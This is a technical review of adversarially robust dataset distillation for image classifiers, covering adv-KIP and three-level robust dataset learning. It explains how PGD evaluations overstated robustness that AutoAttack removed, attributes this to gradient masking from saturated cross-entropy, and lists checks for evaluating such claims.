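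Two images are similar in this sense if changing the weights to raise the output on one also raises it on the other. This follows from a single step of gradient descent. With squared loss and step size $\eta$, the weights change by $-\eta\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$. To first order, the output on some other image $x$ then changes by

$$-\eta\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

So the kernel determines how far an error on one training image moves the prediction on any other image.

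In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel converges to a fixed function that doesn't depend on the random draw, and it stays constant throughout training. Each hidden unit changes less as the width grows, but the units' combined change is still large enough for the network to learn.

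The limiting kernel needs no network at all. For fully connected layers with activation function $\sigma$, Jacot and colleagues gave a recursion that builds it one layer at a time. It starts from

$$\Theta^{(1)}(x,x')=\Sigma^{(1)}(x,x')=\tfrac{1}{n_0}\,x\cdot x'+\beta^2 ,$$

where $n_0$ is the number of pixel values and $\beta$ sets the influence of the bias terms. Each further layer applies

$$\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)\big]+\beta^2,\qquad \Theta^{(\ell+1)}=\Theta^{(\ell)}\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(u)\,\sigma'(v)\big]+\Sigma^{(\ell+1)},$$

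where $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian random numbers whose variances and covariance come from $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$. The result depends only on the depth, the activation function and the spread of the starting weights.

This kernel's value for two images depends only on their dot products with each other and with themselves. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would leave all the values unchanged, so the kernel doesn't capture which pixels are neighbours. That is a serious limitation for photographs, and most of the adv-KIP datasets come from kernels of this type.

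Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, supplied the link to kernel regression. With a fixed kernel and squared loss, the equation for the network's outputs has an exact solution. Averaged over random starting weights, the prediction after training time $t$ is

$$\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\Theta t}\big)\,Y ,$$

where $\Theta$ without arguments is the table of kernel values on the training images $X$. The exponential vanishes as training goes on, and what remains is the kernel regression formula with the neural tangent kernel (NTK) as its similarity function. So kernel regression with the NTK gives the average prediction of infinitely wide networks trained to the end, without training any of them.

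The correspondence is exact only in that limit. Lee and colleagues found good agreement for networks of practical width, including a wide residual network, but they also cite an argument that networks in this regime may be too simple to represent realistic ones. Researchers therefore have to test whether a dataset tuned for the kernel also suits a particular finite network.

### Kernel Inducing Points

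Nguyen, Chen and Lee (2020), in *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression*, used this correspondence for dataset distillation. Their algorithm, Kernel Inducing Points (KIP), works with two sets of images. The support set $(X_S,Y_S)$ is the synthetic training set, and the target set $(X_T,Y_T)$ consists of real images that play the part of test data. KIP changes the support images to minimise

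$$L(X_S,Y_S)=\tfrac12\big\|\,Y_T-K_{TS}\,(K_{SS}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,Y_S\big\|^2 ,$$

where $K_{TS}$ holds the similarities between target and support images. The expression inside the norm is the error that the fully trained classifier makes on the targets.

Differentiating through a real training run involves second-order derivatives. With the closed form, ordinary first-order gradient descent is enough. The support images enter the loss only through the two similarity tables, and the chain rule gives

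$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X_S}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial K_{SS}}\,\frac{\partial K_{SS}}{\partial X_S}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial K_{TS}}\,\frac{\partial K_{TS}}{\partial X_S}.$$

A small example shows what the gradient does. Let every "image" be a single number and let the similarity be $k(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$. There is one support image at 0 and one target at 1, both with label 1. The trained classifier predicts $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$ for the target, and moving the support image towards the target lowers the loss. The gradient is about −0.24, so a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1 moves the support image to 0.24. The prediction for the target then rises to 0.75 without any retraining.

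Nguyen, Novak and colleagues (2021), in *Dataset Distillation with Infinitely Wide Convolutional Networks*, point out that differentiating the loss with respect to the kernel tables takes little compute, since it needs only matrix multiplication and inversion. Differentiating the kernel values with respect to the pixels takes far more. For convolutional kernels with pooling layers, they had to spread the work over hundreds of accelerators per run. A kernel classifier trained on the resulting ten synthetic images, one per class, reached 64.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

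Finite networks did less well on such data. With 50 images per class, the best network reached 68.6% accuracy, 4.5 percentage points below the kernel classifier. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the gap was more than 17 points. Nguyen and colleagues expected some drop because they had optimised the images for the kernel, not the network.

### Adding the attacker

None of this involves robustness, and plain KIP datasets provide almost none. Tsilivis and colleagues changed the objective by attacking the target images before measuring the error on them:

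$$\min_{X_S,\,Y_S}\;\big\|\,Y_T-K(X_T+\tilde\delta,\,X_S)\,K_{SS}^{-1}\,Y_S\big\| ,$$

$$\tilde\delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;L_{\mathrm{ce}}\big(K(X_T+\delta,\,X_S)\,K_{SS}^{-1}\,Y_S,\;Y_T\big).$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The second line is the attack on the trained kernel classifier, and the first line optimises the dataset to make this classifier as robust as possible to that attack. The budget applies only to the target images, and the algorithm does not limit how far the support images may move from the original photographs.

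In the one-number example, suppose the attacker can move the target by 0.3. The attacker's best move is away from the support image, to 1.3, where the prediction is only 0.43. The gradient at that point is about −0.32, so the support image moves to 0.32 instead of 0.24. After this step the prediction at 1.3 is 0.62, compared with 0.57 after the plain KIP step.

The full algorithm runs as follows.

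1. Draw the support images and their labels from the real training set.
2. Draw a batch of target images, also from the training set.
3. Attack the targets with PGD, using the gradient of the kernel classifier's cross-entropy loss.
4. Holding the attacked targets fixed, take a gradient step on the support images that lowers the loss.
5. Take a similar step on the support labels.
6. Return to step 2 with fresh targets, and stop when robust accuracy on validation images no longer improves.

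Adversarial training also alternates between attack and update, but it updates a network's weights, whereas adv-KIP updates pixels. The classifier attacked in step 3 has always finished training on the current support set. Kernel regression makes this practical because the weights $K_{SS}^{-1}Y_S$ stay fixed during the attack and need computing only once per round.

A support set of 40,000 images gives a similarity table with 1.6 billion entries, which change after every update to the images. The table between those images and 10,000 targets has another 400 million entries, which change at every PGD step.

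Computational demands explain several of Tsilivis and colleagues' choices. In all their experiments, a larger support set gave better results, while the number of targets mattered much less. With fully connected kernels, they could use 30,000 support images on MNIST and 40,000 on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 targets for each. With the three-layer convolutional kernel on MNIST, they could use only 5,000 support images and 1,000 targets. They did not produce large datasets with convolutional kernels, which are better suited to photographs.

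They tried both squared error and cross-entropy as the loss in steps 4 and 5, and cross-entropy was marginally better on MNIST. They tried attacks of one, six and ten steps, and chose ten for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10. Data optimised against many steps also gave robustness to the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They write the image and label updates as plain gradient descent with the same learning rate.

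Learned labels can be spread across classes instead of being a one and nine zeros, so an image might be labelled mostly "truck" with some "automobile". Nguyen and colleagues found in 2020 that learned labels often made KIP data worse for neural networks, perhaps because the labels overfit the kernel classifier. Tsilivis and colleagues saw little difference either way and used learned labels. The original KIP algorithm allows a different kernel in each round, which makes the data less dependent on any one architecture, but Tsilivis and colleagues optimised each dataset for a single kernel.

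### Results on the kernel classifiers

The first test was whether the optimisation achieves its own aim. On MNIST, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, robust accuracy started near zero and rose during optimisation, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The convolutional kernel with 5,000 support images ended at 96.31% clean accuracy and 76.62% under PGD. A seven-layer fully connected kernel with six times as many images reached 97.21% clean accuracy but only 50.34% under PGD, so the architecture evidently mattered more here than the number of images.

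On CIFAR-10, a three-layer fully connected kernel with 40,000 support images reached 60.14% clean accuracy and 36.30% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. An earlier version of the paper reported 59.95% and 21.56% with the same kernel depth and dataset size. Clean accuracy is nearly the same in both versions, so robust accuracy must be sensitive to some detail of the optimisation or the attack.

A clean accuracy of 60% is low for CIFAR-10, but most of the shortfall comes from the kernel. Nguyen and colleagues reached 64.6% with 10,000 KIP images and a fully connected kernel with one hidden layer, using data augmentation and no attacks. So making the data resist PGD seems to have lowered clean accuracy only a little.

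Tsilivis and colleagues report that nobody had previously observed kernel classifiers resisting PGD. Ordinary adversarial training does not apply directly to these classifiers, because their predictions come from a formula rather than from weights that can be updated under attack. The test was mild, though. On MNIST they attacked with the same number of PGD steps that they had used to build the data, and the convolutional kernel's accuracy fell from 94.82% under the one-step attack to 76.62% under ten steps. Given that drop, more steps might well lower accuracy further.

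### Transfer to neural networks

A kernel classifier needs its whole support set at prediction time, and few people would use one for images, so the data are useful mainly if neural networks trained on them are also robust. Tsilivis and colleagues first tried the most favourable case, fully connected networks with the same depth as the kernel and 1,024 units per layer. They trained these with the Adam optimiser and tuned the learning rate.

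Some robustness carried over from the kernels to the neural networks. On MNIST, the seven-layer network had 97.45% clean accuracy and 40.70% under PGD-40, compared with 50.34% for its kernel under a shorter attack. On CIFAR-10, the three-layer network's clean accuracy was 46.33%, about 14 points below the kernel's, but its accuracy under PGD-20 was 39.15%, slightly above the kernel's. The attack lowered the network's accuracy by about seven points and the kernel's by almost 24.

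On MNIST, Tsilivis and colleagues trained their simple CNN on the data they had optimised for the seven-layer fully connected kernel. The CNN reached 98.03% clean accuracy and 97.14% under PGD-40, whereas the kernel itself kept only about half its accuracy under a ten-step attack. An adversarially trained version of the same CNN reached 95.82% under PGD-40, so standard training on the optimised data appeared to give more robustness than adversarial training.

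On CIFAR-10 the margin was wider. The simple CNN trained on adv-KIP data had 72.10% clean accuracy and 67.03% under PGD-20 at 8/255, compared with 58.07% and 31.49% after adversarial training on the original images. If these figures were right, standard training on the optimised dataset would have more than doubled robust accuracy and improved clean accuracy by 14 points.

There were reasons to doubt the result before anyone ran a better attack. Accuracy under PGD nearly doubled, from 36.30% with the kernel to 67.03% with a convolutional network trained on the same dataset. One would expect the protection to weaken, because the dataset was optimised to make a fully connected kernel robust. That kernel treats a photograph as an unordered list of pixel values, and a CNN is a different kind of classifier. Better clean accuracy explains part of the increase, since no classifier can be robust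 on images it gets wrong. But the attack also removed a smaller share of the CNN's clean accuracy, about a fourteenth, compared with two fifths for the kernel.

Training was also unusual in that clean accuracy rose quickly, while accuracy under PGD began to rise only once clean accuracy had almost stopped improving. Tsilivis and colleagues suggested that the kernel formula causes this because it describes a network at the end of training, so the data are optimised for that stage. The same pattern would appear if the network gradually became more confident until its gradients were too small for PGD to follow.

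### The same networks under AutoAttack

AutoAttack removed almost all of the apparent robustness. The table gives mean accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The first three columns of figures are for networks trained in the standard way on adv-KIP data from the three-layer fully connected kernel. The last column is for the same architectures after adversarial training on the original images.

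| Network | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 72.10 | 67.03 | 0.00 | 26.18 |
| AlexNet | 68.87 | 49.06 | 0.89 | 18.95 |
| VGG11 | 74.88 | 53.18 | 0.27 | 23.85 |

For the simple CNN, essentially every test image had an adversarial example within the budget, and PGD had failed to find it for two thirds of the images. On MNIST, the simple CNN's accuracy fell from about 97% under PGD to 0.00% under AutoAttack, whichever of the three fully connected kernels had produced its data. The adversarially trained version kept 88.77% accuracy under AutoAttack.

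Results are similar under the $\ell_2$ norm. Under PGD with a budget of 128/255, the simple CNN classified 70.79% of test images correctly, only 1.3 points below its clean accuracy. AutoAttack at the same budget reduced this to 0.14%. AlexNet reached 3.94% and VGG11 8.56% under AutoAttack, so those two networks may be slightly robust, but far less than PGD suggested.

The adversarially trained networks are weak baselines. Tsilivis and colleagues trained them without data augmentation, to match the conditions for their own datasets, and used small or dated architectures. The best figure in the last column is 26.18%, whereas Mądry and colleagues' network kept 44.04% under the same suite. Still, the baselines are adequate for comparing training methods. When AutoAttack replaced PGD, the adversarially trained simple CNN lost about five points, from 31.49% to 26.18%, and the adv-KIP version lost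 all 67. Both versions have the same architecture, so the difference comes from the training.

This outcome is possible because the objective is defined by the worst perturbation within the budget, but the algorithm can use only the perturbation that PGD finds. The loss therefore falls just as much when a change to the dataset makes adversarial examples harder for PGD to find as when it removes them. However, adversarial training makes the same substitution and its robustness largely survives AutoAttack, so using PGD inside the optimisation can't be the full explanation.

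When trained on adv-KIP data, the simple CNN, AlexNet and VGG11 at least looked robust under PGD, but ResNet20, a small residual network, did not. It had the highest clean accuracy of the four, 81.53%, but APGD-CE, the version of PGD inside AutoAttack, cut this to 0.36%, and the full AutoAttack suite cut it to zero. With adversarial training, ResNet20 kept 35.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than any of the others, so the architecture can be robust. It had also been by far the weakest of the four under $\ell_\infty$ PGD when trained on the new robust features dataset. Tsilivis and colleagues could not explain why it differed. Its distance from the fully connected kernel is not a sufficient explanation, since AlexNet and VGG11 are also convolutional networks very unlike that kernel.

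## Why gradient-based tests overstated robustness

Networks trained on adv-KIP data fail in much the same way as those trained on the RFD. On the simple CNN, PGD finds few adversarial examples, but AutoAttack finds one for almost every image. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence: the network assigns such high probability to its correct answers that the cross-entropy loss barely responds to small changes in the image, which leaves PGD without a useful gradient. The evidence for this explanation is good but mostly indirect.

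### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score $z_i$ per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad L=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of $L$ is $p_y-1$ with respect to the correct logit and $p_i$ with respect to each wrong one. Because the probabilities add up to 1, $p_y-1$ equals minus the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities. The chain rule then gives the gradient that PGD uses:

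$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big).$$

Each bracket is a direction that raises a wrong logit relative to the correct one, which is what an attacker wants. But each bracket is multiplied by the probability of its wrong class, which is tiny when the network is very confident.

If there are two classes and the correct logit leads by 40, the wrong class has a probability of about $e^{-40}\approx4\times10^{-18}$. In exact arithmetic this would not hinder an $\ell_\infty$ attack, since PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so at any lead above about 17, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 and $p_y-1$ becomes exactly 0. The factor $p_i$ may stay nonzero at larger leads, because 32-bit numbers can be far smaller than $10^{-18}$ as long as nothing larger is added to them. It can still be lost to rounding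 in later steps of the calculation, and at a lead of about 104 it becomes zero as well. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, and PGD leaves the image unchanged.

Dividing both logits by ten reduces the lead to 4 and raises the probability of the wrong class to about 0.018, which 32-bit arithmetic handles easily. This gives the attacker the gradient signal back without changing any of the network's predictions, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is larger.

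Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a published CIFAR-10 defence, at a budget of 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which AutoAttack uses in its targeted form, makes the rescaling unnecessary. The untargeted form is

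$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Take logits of 40 for the correct class and 0 and −10 for two wrong ones. The loss is $-40/50=-0.8$. After division by ten it is $-4/5$, which is again −0.8. Since the two versions agree on every image, their gradients with respect to the pixels agree too. The gradient is also a reasonable size. Raising the runner-up's logit by 1 changes the loss at a rate of 1/50, compared with $4\times10^{-18}$ for cross-entropy.

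A simpler loss by Carlini and Wagner, $\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$, also avoids the rounding problem because it contains no exponentials. It is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. Unlike DLR, it depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient.

### The same failure elsewhere

Large logits had already misled researchers in 2016. Defensive distillation, a defence from that year, trains a network with its logits divided by a "temperature" of 100, then removes the division when the network is used. To fit the training data despite the division, the network learns logits about 100 times larger. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported a mean total logit size of 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. An existing attack had succeeded on only 0.45%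 of MNIST digit images. After Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature again and made two other small changes to the attack, it succeeded on 96.4%.

Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), confirms that most gradients of the distilled network were exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. However, the one-step fast gradient sign attack still failed after the division, which the paper does not explain. Evidently, an attack can face other obstacles besides saturation.

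This can also happen when training doesn't use a temperature. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ordinary networks, trained on two-class voting datasets, that often give one class a probability of exactly 1. Attacks on two of these architectures encountered zero gradients, which the paper traces to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. A modified DLR loss solved the problem, as the standard version needs at least three classes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined a defence that weights training examples unequally, and found a subtler form of masking that was hard to detect without rescaling the logits.

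### What the four attacks reveal

AutoAttack's overall figure doesn't show which of its attacks succeeded, so Tsilivis and colleagues also ran each of the four separately. The table gives accuracies in percent at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Training data and network | Clean | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adv-KIP, simple CNN | 72.10 | 66.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
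| adv-KIP, AlexNet | 68.87 | 44.55 | 1.44 | 7.42 | 5.41 |
| adv-KIP, VGG11 | 74.88 | 48.81 | 0.63 | 6.33 | 9.06 |
| adv-KIP, ResNet20 | 81.53 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Public RFD, simple CNN | 65.25 | 60.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Public RFD, AlexNet | 57.07 | 21.42 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Public RFD, VGG11 | 68.41 | 38.46 | 0.95 | 4.42 | 6.31 |
| Public RFD, ResNet20 | 72.36 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

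The simple CNN trained on the new $\ell_\infty$ version of the RFD behaves similarly, with 52.18% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.00% under both targeted APGD and FAB.

APGD-CE and targeted APGD differ mainly in their loss: the first uses cross-entropy and the second uses targeted DLR. In the first row of the table, accuracy is 66.33% under APGD-CE and zero under targeted APGD. The network's logits therefore have useful gradients, which APGD-CE loses when it passes them through cross-entropy. Targeted APGD also aims at nine wrong classes in turn, so the change of loss may not explain the whole drop. Carlini and colleagues note that targeted attacks sometimes do better than untargeted ones, since raising the score of one wrong class is a different search from lowering the score of the correct class. The result from FAB, which uses differences between logits and never computes cross-entropy, agrees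 with the result from targeted APGD.

Square uses no gradients, yet it cut the simple CNN's accuracy to 0.03%, which shows that adversarial examples for this model are easy to find by trial and error. For at least 66.3% of all test images, Square found an adversarial example where APGD-CE had not. According to Carlini and colleagues, a sound evaluation should have very few such images.

But Square did no better than targeted APGD on the simple CNN. In this respect, the CNN is more like Pang and colleagues' network than Xiao and colleagues', on which Square beat every gradient attack.

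APGD-CE alone breaks ResNet20 on the public RFD, as it does on adv-KIP data, so neither dataset causes masking in every architecture.

Two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed conflict for the simple CNN on adv-KIP data. A black-box attack beats a white-box one, which is a clear warning, but the one-step attack does not beat the iterative one (accuracy is 67.45% under FGSM and 67.03% under PGD-20). Someone who checked only the second sign would have passed the network. How much the extra steps strengthen the attack is more informative than whether they do. Nineteen extra steps lowered accuracy by 0.4 points here and by about 2.5 points for the same CNN after adversarial training.

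Some robustness may be real at smaller budgets. When Tsilivis and colleagues halved the $\ell_2$ budget to 64/255, VGG11 trained on adv-KIP data kept 31.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, and VGG11 trained on the public RFD kept 26.33%. The ResNet-50 that Ilyas and colleagues trained on the original photographs kept only 4.49% at a similar budget under a weaker attack, though the comparison is rough because the architectures differ. The simple CNN kept 7.48% with adv-KIP and 10.42% with RFD, and less than 0.1% with either at half the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

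### Loss and confidence during training

Tsilivis and colleagues also tracked the simple CNN's loss during training, separating test images by whether it classified them correctly. The loss and the size of its gradient shrank towards zero on correctly classified images but grew on misclassified ones, where the average gradient norm exploded. With adversarial training, by contrast, the loss fell on both groups together.

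Growing logits would produce this split. The loss is about $4\times10^{-18}$ when the correct class leads by 40 and about 40 when a wrong class does. Doubling all the logits shrinks the first loss to about $2\times10^{-35}$ and doubles the second. The gradient behaves similarly, because the wrong classes' probabilities add up to nearly 1 on a misclassified image. An average over the whole test set would therefore look normal, or even large, and hide the vanishing gradients. PGD needs gradients only on correctly classified images, since the others already count as errors.

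The confidence histograms also fit this. A network's confidence is the probability it assigns to its predicted class, and a well-calibrated network that is 72% accurate has an average confidence of about 72%. The simple CNNs trained on adv-KIP data and on the RFD were extremely confident on nearly every test image, including those they got wrong. The adversarially trained CNN's average confidence was lower than its accuracy.

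The late rise in PGD accuracy on adv-KIP data also points to logit growth. The rise began after about 250 epochs, once the training loss had reached zero. By then the network classifies every training image correctly, and multiplying all its logits by a constant still lowers the loss slightly without changing any label. Further training can therefore increase confidence long after the network has stopped learning anything new about the classes. Logit growth accounts for both this curve and the very similar one that Tsilivis and colleagues found for the RFD, whereas the kernel formula, which they suggested as the cause of the delay, can't explain the RFD curve.

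All of this makes saturation the most likely explanation, but Tsilivis and colleagues did not test it directly. They measured accuracies under different attacks, losses, gradient norms and confidences. They do not report how large the logits were, how many gradient entries were exactly zero, or how PGD performed after dividing the logits by a constant. The last would be the decisive test. If PGD with cross-entropy then reduced the simple CNN's accuracy to almost 0%, saturation would explain the whole gap. If 30% accuracy remained, something else would also be misdirecting the attack, as apparently happened with the one-step attack on distilled networks.

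It is also unclear why these datasets have this effect. Overconfidence alone doesn't seem to explain it, since networks trained on ordinary photographs are often overconfident and PGD still usually breaks them easily. Tsilivis and colleagues don't report how the same CNN performs under PGD when it is trained on the original images for as long and also selected by its accuracy under PGD. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the masking comes from the data and how much from the training.

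Tsilivis and colleagues show that the gradient norm of the three-layer fully connected kernel shrinks while adv-KIP optimises its dataset, before any network has seen the images. This suggests that the data contribute to the small gradients. But small gradients can also be a sign of real robustness, because a small change to the image should barely change a robust classifier's output. They tested the kernel classifiers only with FGSM and PGD, so it is hard to tell whether those classifiers were robust or their small gradients only made the attacks fail. They leave open why gradient methods give false robustness when they optimise data and more genuine robustness when they optimise weights.

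### Two attempted repairs

If cross-entropy misleads the attacker, an obvious remedy is to build the dataset with a different loss. Tsilivis and colleagues tried this by replacing cross-entropy with DLR in the inner loop of adv-KIP, where PGD attacks the kernel classifier. In a separate variant they changed the outer loop, which updates the images, and used the loss from TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training:

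$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{x'}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big).$$

This adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for how far an attack within the budget can move the prediction. The table compares both variants with the original method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each cell gives percent accuracy under PGD-20, then under AutoAttack.

| Network | Original adv-KIP | DLR in the inner loop | TRADES in the outer loop |
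|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 67.03 / 0.00 | 64.88 / 0.00 | 58.03 / 0.00 |
| AlexNet | 49.06 / 0.89 | 47.08 / 0.11 | 47.08 / 0.29 |
| VGG11 | 53.18 / 0.27 | 62.76 / 2.11 | 60.61 / 3.58 |

Neither change helped much. The best AutoAttack result was 3.58%, for VGG11, but it had a standard deviation of 2.01 points over three runs. The TRADES variant also lowered VGG11's clean accuracy by more than six points.

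The DLR variant probably failed because it changes the inner-loop attack on the kernel, and the network is trained only afterwards, on the finished dataset. That training can still continue until the logits are huge. Even if the logits were smaller, the network would be no more robust. PGD would just find the adversarial examples that Square already finds, and the reported accuracy would drop to its true level.

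*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work showing that some hyperparameter settings mask the gradients of TRADES-trained networks, which inflates their measured robustness.

### Checks for a robust dataset

Following the standard guidance on evaluating defences would have quickly shown that gradient-based tests overstated robustness for both datasets. The guidance is written for defended models, but most of it also applies to a network trained on a supposedly robust dataset.

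- Attack with several losses, including one computed from the logits, and with both targeted and untargeted versions. Tramèr and colleagues add that the loss should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always makes for a stronger attack. Some defence papers used losses for which even a perfect optimiser could fail to find an adversarial example.
- Run a gradient-free attack and compare it with the gradient attacks image by image. Carlini and colleagues also recommend an attack that sees only the predicted label, because a network can hide information in its scores as well as in its gradients. Such attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, far beyond the 5,000 that AutoAttack gives Square.
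- Try transferred examples. For a dataset claim, the natural source is the same architecture trained on the original photographs, whose gradients the synthetic data can't have affected. An adversarially trained network is another good source.
- Use different attacks for building, selecting and testing. adv-KIP used PGD for all three. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, and warn that a model will not resist strong attacks if the attack used in training fails to find adversarial examples reliably.
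- Plot accuracy against the budget and the number of steps. Doubling the steps should make no difference once the attack has converged. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, so accuracy above chance at that point means that the attack is failing.
- Train the same architecture in the same way on the original images and run the same attacks. Carlini and colleagues describe a related control, useful for some defences, in which one removes the defence components and attacks what is left. If the remaining model still looks robust, some incidental change is probably blocking the attack.
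- Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, instead of averaging over attacks.

More recent diagnostics take less work. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep cross-entropy but divide the logits by the gap between the two largest, treating that gap as a constant when they compute the gradient. In the example above, the lead of 40 becomes 1 and the wrong class's probability rises to 0.27. Testers therefore don't have to search for a good divisor by hand. An improved version also multiplies the rescaled logits by a factor derived from their analysis of rounding errors. It did better than cross-entropy and DLR in their own tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also criticise DLR for ignoring most of the logits.

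*Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress an image before classifying it, and replaces the gradient of one compression model with random noise. The attack worked about as well as before, which suggests the real gradient carried little information. The same substitution would take minutes on a network trained on synthetic data.

*DRIFT* (2025) reports gradient norms for its defence and compares the computed slope of the loss with the slope measured by moving the image slightly in ten random directions. The comparison catches incorrect gradients, but a saturated network could pass it, because a flat loss has a slope of zero by either method. The norms are more useful for detecting saturation, if they are reported separately for correctly classified images.

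Carlini and colleagues say their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item on it. In April 2026, *Auto-ART* still found no single procedure for gradient masking that covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems. An ordinary classifier trained on a fixed dataset is the easiest of these cases, because it has no random components and every operation in it has a usable derivative. For such a classifier, rerunning PGD with rescaled logits and then running Square would have been enough to cast doubt on the 67%.

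## Robust dataset learning by three-level optimisation

adv-KIP replaces the neural network with a kernel formula, which makes it possible to compute how each training image affects the trained classifier. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, kept the network and simplified its training run instead. Networks fine-tuned on their data hold on to a good part of their accuracy under AutoAttack, though only at budgets well below the usual 8/255.

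### Three nested problems

Write $x_i$ for the original training images, $y_i$ for their labels and $x_i^{\mathrm{rob}}$ for the synthetic images, which together form the set $X^{\mathrm{rob}}$. The objective is

$$\min_{X^{\mathrm{rob}}}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}-x_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta(X^{\mathrm{rob}}),\,x_i^{\mathrm{adv}},\,y_i\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(X^{\mathrm{rob}})=\arg\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,\,x_i^{\mathrm{rob}},\,y_i).$$

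The lowest level fits a classifier to the synthetic images. The middle level attacks that classifier on the original images, and the top level changes the synthetic images to lower the loss under attack. The objective is nearly the same as that of adv-KIP, but the labels stay unchanged and each original image has exactly one synthetic counterpart.

For a neural network, the lowest level has no closed form. Wu and colleagues say that approximating it takes tens of thousands of gradient steps, and that storing the gradient information from all of them would exhaust the computer's memory. They therefore use a single step from the current weights $\theta_{t-1}$, with learning rate $\gamma$:

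$$\theta(X^{\mathrm{rob}})\approx\theta_{t-1}-\gamma\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta L(\theta_{t-1},\,x_i^{\mathrm{rob}},\,y_i).$$

A first-order expansion shows what this does. Let $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ be the average loss on the attacked originals and $L_{\mathrm{rob}}$ the average loss on the synthetic images. After the step,

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_t)\approx L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_{t-1})-\gamma\,\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_{t-1})\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta_{t-1}).$$

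The synthetic images affect only the last factor. Changing them to lower the attacked loss therefore means aligning their training gradient with the gradient from the attacked originals. A standard training step on the synthetic images then does roughly what a step of adversarial training would do.

Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, both with weight 0.5, and there is one image $(1,\ 0.2)$ with label $+1$. The loss is 1 minus the score. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 lowers both inputs and gets $(0.7,\ -0.1)$. The first input still raises the score for the right label, but the second now lowers it. With $\gamma=0.01$, the derivative of the attacked loss with respect to the synthetic image is $(-0.007,\ 0.001)$, so the algorithm raises the synthetic image's first input and lowers its second. After enough of these steps, the second input becomes negative, and training on the synthetic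 image then reduces the second weight, which the attacker was exploiting.

The exact objective concerns the network at the end of training, but the approximation accounts for only the next training step. The method does not guarantee that full training on the finished images will produce a robust network. Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a linear classifier on an artificial distribution, but for real networks the evidence is only experimental.

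### The algorithm

The settings below are those for CIFAR-10.

1. Load the starting weights $\theta_0$ into the classifier and copy the original images into the synthetic set. The paper sets $\theta_0$ to "the weights of the classifier", which presumably means a network already trained on the original photographs.
2. Take a batch of original images and the synthetic images that correspond to them.
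3. Update the classifier with one gradient step on the synthetic batch, at a learning rate of 0.01.
4. Attack the updated classifier on the original batch with ten steps of PGD, each of size $\varepsilon/10$, starting from the unperturbed images.
5. Work out how the attacked loss depends on each pixel of the synthetic images through the update in step 3. Move every pixel value by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the loss.
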